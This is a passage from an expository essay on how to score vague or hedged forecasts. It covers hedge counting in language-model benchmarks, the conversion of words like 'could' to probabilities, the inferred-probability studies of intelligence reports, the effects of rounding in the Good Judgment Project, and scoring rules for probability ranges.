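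The benchmark's normal scoring accepts extra columns, so these hedges count as correct. Sullutrone and colleagues then counted them as wrong, using 158 conversations per model about questions in which one term could match several columns. Qwen3.5, which had hedged 29 times, fell from 82.9% to 64.6% and from second place to eighth out of ten. The older Qwen2.5-32B, which had hedged only three times, rose to second. It isn't obvious which ranking is better. A user who gets both columns has the right addresses and can ignore the rest. But 97% of the hedges came in conversations where the model had not obtained a relevant clarification from the user, so models were mostly hedging where they could have asked.

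### Counting hedges separately

Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, avoid the choice by sorting replies into refusals, hedges and answers. They built a system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports and tested it on 100 questions, 10 of which the reports could not answer. They counted a reply as a hedge if it admitted that the evidence was missing but still offered something nearby, such as related information that didn't settle the question.

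On the ten unanswerable questions in the first run, MARO hedged nine times, answered once and never simply refused. It behaved properly on nine of the ten if hedges count as refusals, and on none if they count as answers. Khoeurn and colleagues argue that neither figure describes what a reader of the replies sees. A simpler system refused all ten questions, but it also refused 18 of the 90 questions that the reports could answer.

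A fairly crude script sorts the replies. It looks for set phrases such as "cannot be confirmed" and counts a reply containing one as a refusal if the reply is shorter than 400 characters and as a hedge otherwise. Its decisions about refusals matched human decisions in 67 of 80 cases, compared with 45 of 80 for the language model used as a judge, but nobody checked by hand how the script separated hedges from answers. Benchmarks also define "hedge" differently. In SimpleQA's instructions it means an answer with a softening phrase, and on the FACTS Leaderboard it means a reply that gives no answer, so a reader shouldn't compare hedging rates between tests without checking the definitions.

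### Is the mark a verdict on the claim?

There is a logical objection to counting uncommitted claims against the speaker. If a geologist says that a volcano could erupt this year and it doesn't, the geologist has said nothing false, because "could" allows for a quiet year. A grader who marks the warning "incorrect" seems to have misunderstood the word.

Defenders can answer that the mark isn't meant to judge whether the claim is true. An examiner who gives no points for a blank answer isn't claiming that the blank is false. Similarly, a chess player can lose on time in a winning position. If everyone knows beforehand that only committed predictions earn points, a true statement can earn none without paradox.

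This is a good answer for the zero-point rule, since a score of zero doesn't look like a verdict. It is less convincing when the grader ignores the hedge, because the grader is then testing a different sentence, "the volcano will erupt", and holding the geologist to it. That is reasonable on SimpleQA, where each question asks for one answer and "I think it's Malia and Sasha" is plainly the model's best guess. But the geologist may think an eruption is unlikely and warn of it because it would kill thousands of people. Treating every "could" as "will" penalizes speakers for honestly reporting low probabilities.

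Marking every hedge wrong is even harder to defend. The mark depends only on the wording, so the grader could give it on the day of the warning, and a warning that a volcano could erupt would count as an error even if the volcano then erupted. If the mark is meant as a penalty for vagueness, it should be totaled separately from mistaken predictions. Otherwise, a reader who sees ten errors can't tell whether the speaker made ten wrong predictions or wrote "could" ten times.

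The defense also holds only if somebody announced the convention beforehand. OpenAI published SimpleQA's instructions, so developers can train their models with the rule in mind. The Hamilton students picked their pundits at random and scored them afterwards, so the pundits had no chance to adjust. The scores may describe the pundits' habits, but they don't show that the pundits broke a rule they had accepted.

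Even if the rule is announced, the grader has to recognize hedges, and a word list isn't enough. A grader who treats every "could" as a hedge would also give no credit for testable claims about ability, such as the estimate by the Joint Chiefs' staff of how soon the Cuban Army could reach the landing area.

Publishing the counts of right, wrong and hedged claims next to the total removes some of these problems. The Hamilton students did this for every pundit, so a reader who disagrees with giving hedged claims a zero can recalculate Parker's score under a different rule.

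## Converting the words to an implied probability

A geologist who warns that a volcano could erupt this year doesn't mean 100%, and probably doesn't mean 50%. If a grader reads the warning as 5%, its Brier score is 0.0025 if the volcano doesn't erupt and about 0.90 if it does. Warnings about unlikely dangers then carry almost no penalty, unless such dangers turn out to be common. The grader also has to justify choosing 5%, which is difficult.

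The main argument for conversion is that readers already do it. Someone who reads that a bank's computers could fail has to decide whether to pay for a backup, and the decision depends on how likely they think a failure is. There is some evidence that readers infer a likelihood from vague prose. In Stastny and Lehner (2018), *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, experienced analysts made forecasts before and after reading intelligence reports. They changed their forecasts 190 times, and 153 of those changes were toward the probability they thought the report implied.

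Having somebody else convert the words to a number also stops writers from reinterpreting their words once the outcome is known. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, cite Tetlock's finding that political analysts misremember their numerical forecasts by 10 to 15 percentage points, in the direction of what happened. They suspect that the problem is worse with words, and that analysts honestly remember "may occur" as having meant "probable" if the event occurred and "improbable" if it didn't.

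A grader who requires numbers from the writers will also have few estimates to score. According to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, two researchers looked at 379 declassified US estimates and found only one that set out several scenarios with a rough probability for each.

The implied probability can come from an official table of terms, from a fixed value such as 50%, or from people who read the claim.

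### Official tables

*Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), a directive known as ICD 203, requires US intelligence analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of seven terms. The terms run from "almost no chance" or "remote" (1–5%) to "almost certain" or "nearly certain" (95–99%). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a similar scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

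Neither table has an entry for "might", "may", "could" or "cannot rule out". The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an older estimate of the country's nuclear intentions, defines most of them on an opening page that explains its vocabulary.

| Phrase | ODNI | Mastrandrea and colleagues | National Intelligence Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | Above even |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | Above even |
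| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | Below even |
| Might, may | No entry | No entry | The analysts cannot assess the likelihood |
| Cannot rule out | No entry | No entry | Unlikely or remote, but serious enough to mention |

A grader can therefore roughly convert "cannot rule out" to a probability. On the ICD 203 scale, "unlikely or remote" covers 1% to 45%. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast at the midpoint of "remote" (3%) gets a Brier score of 0.001, and one at the midpoint of "unlikely" (32.5%) gets 0.11. Both are better than the score for a 50% forecast. If the event does happen, the scores are 0.94 and 0.46. But a number may not be enough to score the claim. In one of the estimate's own examples, the analysts could not rule out that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon from abroad, or would do so in the future. A grader who settled on 3% would still have to find out whether a secret purchase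 had taken place.

The explanatory page defines "might" to mean that the analysts cannot assign a probability. The estimate mostly follows this definition. It says that some combination of pressure and incentives "might" persuade Iran to extend the halt in its weapons program, and adds that it is difficult to specify the combination. A grader who put a number on that sentence would contradict the estimate's published definition.

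Even when a word appears in the tables, its score depends on which table is used. The midpoint of "likely" is 67.5% in ICD 203 and 83% on the IPCC scale, so if a "likely" event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.46 under ICD 203 and 0.69 under the IPCC scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, since anything "very likely" is also "likely", and Mastrandrea's team describe the boundaries as "fuzzy". Writers also have to apply the table consistently, and *Confident, likely, or both* mentions criticism that the IPCC's authors did not do so in their Fifth Assessment Report.

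### A fixed value

A grader can avoid these problems by giving every "might" and "could" the same number. The usual choice is 0.5, which Mandel and Barnes used to check their Canadian results. The best support for it comes from *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a CIA survey in which Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on 41 expressions. The analysts' most frequent answer was 50 for "may", "might", "could" and "possibly". Policy officers also chose 50 most often for these words, except "may", which Wark didn't ask them about.

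The agreement was weaker than this suggests. Wark counted a word's meaning as agreed if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most frequent one. Among the analysts, "may" just passed, at 73%, while "might" reached 66%, "could" 60% and "possibly" 53%. Wark also recorded the average when someone marked several percentages, which made 50 a common answer even when people didn't mean even odds. For example, a person who thought that "possible" covered everything from 10 to 90 was recorded as 50.

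A person who answers "anywhere from 10 to 90" has a different opinion from one who puts the probability at 50%. IPCC (2005) told authors not to use the middle of the scale to express a lack of knowledge, and the 2010 guidance repeats the rule for "about as likely as not". Authors with too little evidence to give a probability should describe the evidence instead, for example as "limited" with "low" agreement among experts.

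A probability of 50% would probably have been far too high for one "could" claim cited in the Iran estimate. The estimate compares its 2007 judgments with those of 2005, when analysts wrote that Iran "could" produce enough fissile material for a weapon by the end of the decade if it made faster progress. In 2007 the estimate put the earliest possible date at late 2009 and called this "very unlikely", which is 5–20% in ICD 203. The analysts had two more years of intelligence by then, so the 2007 wording isn't a translation of the 2005 sentence. Still, 50% seems too high for a "could" that described the fastest imaginable schedule.

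A lower fixed value has one advantage over 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If every "might" counts as 10% and a fraction f of the events happen, the average score is

(0.1 − f)² + f(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.8f.

If every "might" is counted as 10%, warnings earn a better average Brier score than 0.25 as long as fewer than 30% come true. But someone has to choose the 10%, and giving every claim the same probability leaves no discrimination between them. The score therefore can't distinguish a writer whose "might" claims concern real dangers from one who gets the same number of hits by luck.

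### Asking independent readers

Readers can take the rest of the document into account. Paul Lehner and two colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a research organization that works for the US government, developed a method for this with Leonard Adelman of George Mason University. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* sets out four steps:

1. The researchers list every event that the document forecasts, staying close to its wording. They leave out forecasts that depend on an "if", but keep events that look too vague to check.
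2. Several people read the document and write down the probability it implies for each event, ignoring their own opinions. They may skip an event. The researchers supply a time period if the document has none, and average the answers.
3. Other people investigate whether each event happened. They see neither the document nor the implied probabilities, and the wording they get doesn't reveal whether the document forecast that the event would happen. They can answer "I don't know".
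4. The researchers score the implied probabilities like any other numerical forecasts.

For example, a 2007 US estimate on Iraq described outside actors as "not likely to be a major driver of violence". The researchers restated this as a dated event, that outsiders would not be a major driver of Iraq's violence between January 2007 and July 2009. One reader inferred a probability of 0.80, another inferred 0.85, and a third declined to answer, so the average was 0.825. One outcome rater judged the statement false and the other didn't know. The study accepted a single verdict if nobody contradicted it, so the event counted as not having happened. The absolute error was 0.825, and the Brier score would have been 0.68.

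Lehner and colleagues list five readers' answers for the same event. The answers average 0.79, so the choice of readers made little difference here. The vagueness of "major driver" mattered more. The same sentence in the estimate also covered "the prospects for stability", which became a separate event with the same implied probability. A rater judged that event true, so its error was only 0.175. Another event, that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, got no score because the raters disagreed about whether it had happened. The readers had also disagreed about the implied probability, answering 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5.

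The researchers applied the method to 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defense publisher Jane's and two US estimates. The same three people read every document, and most of them gave a number for all but one of the 237 events. Where all three answered, their agreement was reasonable, at 0.702 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But one reader's average was 0.711 and another's 0.619, so a document's score depends somewhat on who reads it.

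Outcomes were harder to establish. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, and only 187 of the 237 events received an outcome. Conversion supplied the missing probabilities, but the other 21% of events still couldn't be scored, mostly because nobody could determine whether they had happened.

Raters' errors about which events happened have little effect on the measured calibration. If two equally good raters agree 79% of the time, each is right about 88% of the time, since 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. Such errors pull the observed frequencies toward 50%. If 75% of a set of events happen and the raters are 90% accurate, they will report 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. Correcting for this gave almost the same calibration. For example, the raters judged that 41 of the 51 events with an implied probability of about 0.9 (80%) had happened, and the correction raised this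 to 84%.

Readers might also give higher probabilities to events that they know happened. They rated 11 of the documents years afterwards, but rated three at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same for both groups of documents, which is some evidence against this bias, although three documents from one firm are a small sample.

### Good calibration and poor discrimination

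On average, the implied probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.11, so calibration was fairly good. They did less well at discriminating between events that happened, which had an average implied probability of 0.744, and events that didn't, which averaged 0.517. The paper's figures for the separate documents average a little lower, at about 0.69 and 0.49, which makes the gap slightly smaller. The mean absolute error was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for assigning 50% to every event.

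These results are compatible because of what the writers chose to include. Analysts rarely write about events that are obviously going to happen or obviously not, and they tend to describe what they expect rather than what they don't. As a result, 114 of the 187 implied probabilities lay between 0.7 and 0.9. If a document gives every event a 75% chance and 75% of them happen, its forecasts have perfect calibration but no discrimination, like those of Ann, who gave every event a 30% chance.

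The mean absolute error would be 0.375 in this example, which looks bad partly because absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule, as the researchers acknowledge. It rewards exaggeration, like the rule in Metaculus's example of a die. A forecaster who honestly says 75% could cut the expected error to 0.25 by saying 100%. In the actual study, predicting that all 187 events would happen would have produced an error of 0.385, barely worse than the documents' 0.356. The Brier score would be better for a grader using this method.

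The researchers also compared their results with an early batch of 580 forecasts from the Canadian division, whose analysts had recorded their own numbers. Calibration was similar, but on a standard index of discrimination, where higher is better, the Canadians scored 0.58 and the converted documents 0.24. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the narrow range of forecasts in the documents and consider calibration the more informative comparison. That seems right for judging whether readers can take a document's wording at face value. But readers who want to know which of ten dangers to prepare for need good discrimination, whatever the reason for the documents' low score.

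The study doesn't report results for "might" and "could" separately, so it is unclear how well the method works for them. Most of the implied probabilities were between 0.7 and 0.9, so the good calibration mostly reflects words like "likely". In the earlier analysis by Lehner and colleagues, which covered ten of the documents, only 8 of 144 events had an implied probability of about 50%, and calibration was worst at that level.

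### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner used the method to compare traditional reports with a prediction market, in which members of the US intelligence agencies traded points on future events. They took 99 questions from 41 classified reports that many analysts had worked on. Five experienced analysts served as readers, but most questions had only two or three readers. The researchers posted the same questions on the market and compared each reader's answer with the market's forecast on the day the reader submitted the answer.

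The reports are secret, so the paper gives an invented passage in the same style. The passage's writers "cannot rule out" that members of one group "might seek to confront" another group's militia, which "could prompt a violent response" and lead to widespread fighting. By the definitions in the Iran estimate, "cannot rule out" means that a confrontation is unlikely, and "might" means that nobody can say how likely it is.

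The researchers also had to define the event. They turned this passage into the question of whether a "lethal confrontation" would take place before January 1, 2014, with at least 100 deaths in a week and at least 10 on each side. That question has a clear answer, but the passage contains no death toll, so a reader has to guess how likely the writers thought fighting was, and then how likely it was to be that deadly. Stastny and Lehner kept 28 "fuzzy" questions closer to the original wording and got much the same results.

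The market was more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports as the readers understood them. But two other findings cast doubt on the implied probabilities. Readers' answers differed by 0.5 or more on 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader. The reports also seemed to give a chance of around 50% on 22 questions, but the event happened in only two of them.

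Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who had said 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's 0.188 or the reports' 0.252, though nobody knew that frequency beforehand. The low frequency suggests that the readers inferred probabilities that were much too high, that the writers exaggerated the dangers, or both. The study can't separate these explanations.

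David Mandel, who had scored the Canadian analysts, argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) that the readers were largely reporting their own opinions. They had given a personal forecast on each question just before reading the report, and Mandel doubted that anyone could then put it aside. Judges, for example, have trouble ignoring evidence they have ruled inadmissible. The correlation between the readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they inferred was 0.52. Readers who forecast more accurately also inferred more accurate probabilities from the reports. Across the five readers, the correlation between the two sets of Brier scores was 0.98.

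Mandel also found that the readers' own first forecasts, at 0.194, were about as accurate as the market. The study therefore showed that analysts did worse when guessing what a report implied than when answering the question directly, not that the market's "crowd wisdom" beat individual analysts.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that some correlation is inevitable. If someone guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies the forecast from a weather site, the two lists will be highly correlated because summers are warm, even if the copying is accurate. A better test compares one reader's opinions with the probabilities that a different reader inferred, since the first reader's opinions can't have biased the second reader's work. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came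 from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that bias accounts for roughly 12% of the variation.

This is a good answer to the figure of 0.52, although the estimate is rough. The separate correlations came from as few as 15 questions and ranged from 0.15 to 0.73 for individual readers. This answer doesn't help with the 22 questions on which readers were at least 0.5 apart. Those readers understood the same report very differently, whatever the cause.

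### Whose error is it?

Lehner and Stastny also replied that there may be no correct reading of the reports. The writers may not have had a number in mind, and if they did, it isn't clear why a grader should judge the report by a number they chose not to write. The study measured the reports as readers understood them, so any misunderstanding would help explain the poor score but wouldn't make it wrong.

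Scoring the probability that readers take from a phrase is defensible, but it supports only a narrow conclusion about how well the phrase informed them. For example, the Joint Chiefs gave the Cuba plan a "fair chance" of success. If readers had taken that as 60% and the Trinidad landing had failed, their number would have had a Brier score four times as high as General Gray's 30%. The readers' score is the right one for judging whether the memorandum served the president well, but it would be an unfair measure of Gray's military judgment and a poor basis for deciding whether to ask him again.

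The score for the implied probability also doesn't capture everything readers get from a report. In 37 cases, Stastny and Lehner's readers moved their own forecasts away from what the report implied, and 32 of these changes were improvements. The readers evidently learned something from the analysis even though they rejected its conclusion.

A grader can at least separate some of the writer's vagueness from the forecast. If several readers infer probabilities pᵢ with an average of p̄, and the outcome is y, then

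average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + variance of the pᵢ.

The left side scores each reader's number and then averages the scores. The first term on the right scores the average number, as in the Iraq example. The difference between them is the variance of the readers' numbers, which measures how much they disagree. For the two readers who inferred 0.80 and 0.85, it adds less than 0.001. If one reader infers 0.25 and another 0.75, it adds 0.0625 whether or not the event happens. Scoring readers separately therefore penalizes ambiguous wording that averaging first would hide. Stastny and Lehner tried both methods, and the market beat the reports under each. A phrase that all readers misunderstand in the same way adds no variance, and some of the variance comes from the readers' own biases.

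Writers have much less reason to complain about the conversion if they know it beforehand. An analyst who writes "likely" under ICD 203 has agreed to a range of 55–80%. A grader who uses the midpoint will be at most 12.5 percentage points from any probability in that range, which adds no more than 0.016 to the expected Brier score. The directive also makes writers responsible for being understood, because part of its accuracy standard is that the customer should receive the message the analyst intended. Mandel proposed a fair test along these lines, in which some analysts would use the seven official terms and others would give numbers from the start.

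Where no table applies, writers can test how readers interpret their words. Lehner and Stastny suggest that analysts show a draft to a few readers, ask what probabilities it implies, and make the wording more precise if the answers aren't what they meant. Developers sometimes train language models in a similar way, using a second model as the reader. A writer who sees the readers' estimates and publishes the sentence anyway has little reason to object to a score based on them.

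But telling analysts in advance how each word will be scored doesn't help with "might" while the official tables leave it out. An analyst who knows that "unlikely" counts as 32.5% and "might" has no assigned value can write "might" and go unscored. Adding "might" to the tables at, say, 20% would close that gap. An analyst who thought the probability was 20% could then use the word safely, while one who thought it was 2% would have to write "remote" instead. But an analyst who couldn't assess the likelihood, which is what "might" meant in the Iran estimate, would then have no word for that.

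## Asking the speaker for a number or a range, an event and a date

Instead of assigning a probability to "could", a grader can also ask the speaker for one. The speaker then has to say which event they mean, by what date, and how likely they think it is, before anyone knows the outcome. If the speaker won't do this, the grader records an abstention.

Forecasting tournaments work on this principle. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a series of them. It asked forecasters, for example, who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. IARPA chose topics that mattered to policy makers. According to Friedman and colleagues, the main restriction was that each question be precise enough for judges to record its outcome. Forecasters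 had to answer in percentages, not with words like "could".

The main advantage of asking over conversion is that the speaker chooses both the probability and the event. Stastny and Lehner had to pick the death toll for their question about a "lethal confrontation", but a speaker who sets the threshold can't complain about it later. The drawback is that somebody has to ask before the outcome is known. It is too late to ask the signatories of the 2010 letter to Bernanke for a forecast of inflation in 2012.

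### Restating a warning about a cyberattack

Suppose an official warns that a cyberattack could cause serious disruption. The official can turn this into a forecast as follows:

1. Decide what "could" means. If the official means that attackers are able to shut down a bank, hired hackers can test that now. Suppose the official means that it may actually happen.
2. Choose the event. "Serious disruption" might become "one of the country's five largest banks refuses more than half of its card payments for at least six hours in a row".
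3. Deal with the cause. A software fault can produce the same failure, so the bank or its regulator has to say publicly that an attack was responsible.
4. Set the dates. The failure has to start in 2027, and the public statement has to come by March 31, 2028, because investigations take time.
5. Say who decides doubtful cases. If the bank and the regulator disagree about the cause, the regulator's statement counts.
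6. Give a probability, say 4%.

The first five steps produce the outcome criteria. If the specified failure doesn't happen, the 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0016, and if it does, the forecast gets 0.92. Another official might agree that an attack "could" cause serious disruption but put the same event at 40%. The original wording would have hidden that disagreement.

A restatement most easily goes wrong at step 2. An attack that closed every hospital in the capital wouldn't count under these criteria, although the official would surely think it had confirmed the warning. It helps to imagine a few outcomes beforehand and ask the official whether each should count. If hospital closures should count, they need a separate question. The official can also give separate probabilities for disruptions of different sizes, perhaps 4% for six hours and 0.5% for three days, from which readers learn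 more than they would from the word "serious".

### What rounding costs

This work is worthwhile only if the numbers contain real information, and many analysts doubt that they do. In his textbook on intelligence, which Friedman and colleagues quote, Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". If there is no other difference, rounding forecasts into broad categories should do no harm, and might even help by restraining overconfident people.

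Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's competition. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made these forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour of training on subjects such as base rates. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters".

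The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. They used two bins to represent phrases such as "we assess", which only imply that a statement is probably true, and three to represent low, moderate and high confidence. With three bins, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They also tried seven equal bins and the seven unequal ones in ICD 203, the US directive on analysts' language. Forecasts on the same question resemble each other, so the researchers compared average scores question by question, which cut the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions.

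| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Increase with ICD 203's seven terms | With seven equal bins | With three bins | With two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

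Rounding made every group less accurate, the best forecasters most of all. But the percentages for superforecasters exaggerate the loss, because their scores on many questions were already close to zero. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to three bins changes the forecast to 16.7%. The Brier score is then about 70 times as high, but it has risen by only 0.027. The median increases for superforecasters are much smaller, at 54.7% for three bins and 141.7% for two.

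Ordinary forecasters who used the seven official terms exactly as defined would lose surprisingly little accuracy, less than 1%, by avoiding numbers. This assumes that every reader takes each term at its official midpoint, and real readers often don't. Using only "might" would lose much more because it puts every forecast in a single bin. Rounding every forecast to 50% would give a score of 0.25 on every question, 63% worse than the 0.153 these forecasters achieved.

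Warnings are mostly about unlikely events, so the bottom of the scale matters most. When the researchers rounded forecasts into seven equal bins, every forecast below about 14% became 7%. For superforecasters, this worsened the Brier score by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, it worsened the average by 3.4% but slightly improved the score on the median question. Rounding these low forecasts also improved the average log score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. It is therefore worth knowing whether a forecaster with an excellent record means 2% or 10%, but the distinction is less reliable from anyone else.

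The ability to make fine distinctions doesn't seem to depend on mathematical talent. Forecasters who had training, worked in teams or answered more questions tended to show more useful precision, although some of the effect of answering more questions may be statistical, since a longer record makes small losses easier to detect. Education and numeracy were not associated with precision once the researchers accounted for accuracy. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

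These forecasts were made on average 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not carry over to warnings about the next decade. The study also can't show whether asking for numbers changes how people think, because everyone in the tournament gave numbers. Some critics fear that numbers create "illusions of rigor" or encourage overconfidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser examined that concern separately in 2017.

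### When the speaker has no single number

Some speakers can honestly say they have no single number to give. A weather forecaster with limited data and conflicting models, for example, may only be able to put the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) argues that such a forecaster should be able to report the whole range. If the forecaster has to say 60%, readers can't tell that the models disagree. People who distrust numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe often have a similar complaint.

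A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone about to flip a fair coin would say 50% for heads, and might say the same about a coin that could be biased either way. But ten heads in a row should barely change the forecast for the fair coin and greatly change the forecast for the other. An imprecise forecast, which is a range or set of probabilities, can express this difference. The forecaster could say 50% for the fair coin and 20–80% for the other.

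A range can still be wrong. If someone gives each of 200 unrelated events a 5–15% chance and 60 of them happen, the forecasts were too low, because 30% of the events happened.

As a probability range, "it might happen" runs from just above 0 to 1, which rules out only the claim that the event is impossible. "It might not happen" runs from 0 to just below 1, so the two sentences describe almost the same forecast even though they sound like opposites. No observed frequency could count against either. "Might" doesn't help a bank decide whether to pay for a backup system, because the range includes probabilities at which the backup is worth buying and others at which it isn't. Allowing ranges therefore penalizes vague warnings only if the score favors narrow ranges, and it has to do so without pushing people to report a narrower range than they believe.

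### Charging for width

Epidemiologists faced a version of this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded, collected forecasts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths from modeling teams around the world. The teams submitted ranges, and the organizers scored them with a formula that Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes. If the range runs from l to u and the true value is x, the interval score is

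(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from x to the range, or 0 if x is inside it).

Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes a wide range, and the second penalizes a range that misses the outcome. The grader chooses α, and a smaller α increases the penalty for a miss. Suppose α is 0.2 and a team forecasts 1,000 to 1,500 deaths. If 1,400 people die, the team scores 500. If 1,600 die, it scores 500 + 10 × 100 = 1,500. A team that had forecast 0 to 10,000 would score 10,000 either way. By late 2021 the Hub was using an average of such scores to select the ten best recent models and weight them in its combined forecast.

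This works well for quantities but badly for yes-or-no events. A speaker scores well by giving a narrow range that covers the likely values of x, and for a yes-or-no event x can only be 0 or 1. With α at 0.2, anyone who thinks an event has between a 10% and a 90% chance gets the best expected score by reporting the range from 0 to 1, and anyone who puts it below 10% does best by reporting 0. A speaker can sometimes avoid the problem by forecasting a quantity instead, such as how many hours card payments will fail next year.

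For yes-or-no events, Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, solve an easier problem, in which the forecaster has one number but must pick a range from a fixed list, as weather services often require. They prove that scoring the midpoint of the range with the Brier rule is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide.

The probability ranges in ICD 203 differ in width, which can reward analysts for choosing the wrong term if each term is scored as the midpoint of its range. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 6%. The correct term is "very unlikely" (5–20%), whose midpoint is 12.5%. But 6% is closer to 3%, the midpoint of "remote" (1–5%), so the analyst can expect a better score by calling the coup remote. Midpoint scoring therefore gives analysts a reason to understate some dangers.

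Mitchell and Ferro derive rules that remove this incentive. One of them takes the Brier score of the midpoint and subtracts a quarter of the squared width. Apart from a constant, the score for a range from a to b is then

(a − y)(b − y),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the analyst believes the probability is q, the expected score is (q − a)(q − b) + q(1 − q). The first term is negative only when q is inside the range, so "very unlikely" is now the best answer for the analyst at 6%.

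The grader has to fix the list of ranges beforehand. If speakers could choose their own, they would all choose 0 to 1, which amounts to saying "might". That range scores (0 − y)(1 − y), which is zero, the best possible score, whether the event happens (y = 1) or not (y = 0).

### Why an honest range can't always be the best answer

It is hard to score a speaker who really believes a range and may report any range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In a 2012 version of this work, they proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper for such forecasts if the score is a single real number that changes continuously with the forecast.

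Singh and colleagues prove a closely related result. They call a rule proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other report at every probability the speaker considers possible. A simple case with two reports about rain, "30%" and "anything from 0 to 100%", shows why the result holds. Each report earns one score if it rains and another if it doesn't, so its expected score plotted against the probability of rain is a straight line.

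Someone who believes the probability is exactly 30% must do at least as well by saying "30%" as by saying "anything", so the line for "30%" can't be worse than the line for "anything" at that point. Someone who can't rule out any probability must do at least as well by saying "anything", so the line for "anything" can't be worse at any probability from 0 to 100%. The lines therefore meet at 30% and never cross, which two straight lines can do only if they are the same line. Both reports therefore get the same score whatever the weather.

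The same argument applies to 31% or 80%. A rule that never gives anyone a reason to misreport, in this sense, has to give the same score to "30%", "80%" and "might". If the grader changes the rule to score them differently, some speakers will do better by claiming more or less precision than they have.

Philosophers have argued over this result because it bears on what makes a belief rational. The philosopher James Joyce has held that degrees of belief are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and that a set of probabilities often represents them better than one number. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general form of the theorem to argue that these two views can't both be right.

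The result shows that a score based only on the reported range and the outcome can't make honesty strictly best for everyone. A grader who wants honest ranges therefore has to change what goes into the score or expect less from it. The result doesn't show that ranges are meaningless or that nobody can check them.

### Collecting a range without scoring it

The three researchers who proved the theorem have since worked with two colleagues on a way to learn a speaker's range using the ordinary Brier score. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025), the speaker lists every forecast they would be willing to submit, instead of just one. Suppose they will submit any number that is best according to at least one of the probabilities they take seriously. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the best forecast under each probability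 is that probability itself, so the list is exactly the set of those probabilities.

The list doesn't have to be a continuous range. If a speaker relies on two experts, one at 40% and the other at 60%, the method returns only those two numbers, not the values between them. This can matter when the experts agree on something else. In the paper's example, both experts think two events are independent, but averaging their opinions makes one event more likely when the other happens, which neither expert believes.

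The method depends on how the speaker makes decisions. A very cautious speaker, who wants the best expected score in the worst case, will accept only one forecast, which under the Brier rule is the number in their range closest to 50%. Someone who believes 1–20% would answer 20%, and someone who can't rule out anything would answer 50%. This partly justifies the habit of reading "might" as 50%, since 50% is the one forecast that guarantees a score no worse than 0.25. But the justification depends on the scoring rule. Under another strictly proper rule in the paper, the cautious answer is about 58%.

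Schervish and colleagues don't score the whole list, so they don't contradict the impossibility theorem. A grader could use their method to learn what two speakers believe, but not to determine which of them forecast better.

### Deciding what a missed opportunity costs

Konek keeps the single score but gives up strict propriety. He treats a forecast as a set of bets the speaker would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. A speaker who believes the chance of rain is 20–40% will buy the ticket for 20 cents or less and sell it for 40 cents or more, but will do neither at 30 cents. If it rains, selling a ticket for 40 cents was a mistake, and so was refusing to buy one for 30. Konek's scores add up both kinds of error, accepting bad bets and passing up good ones.

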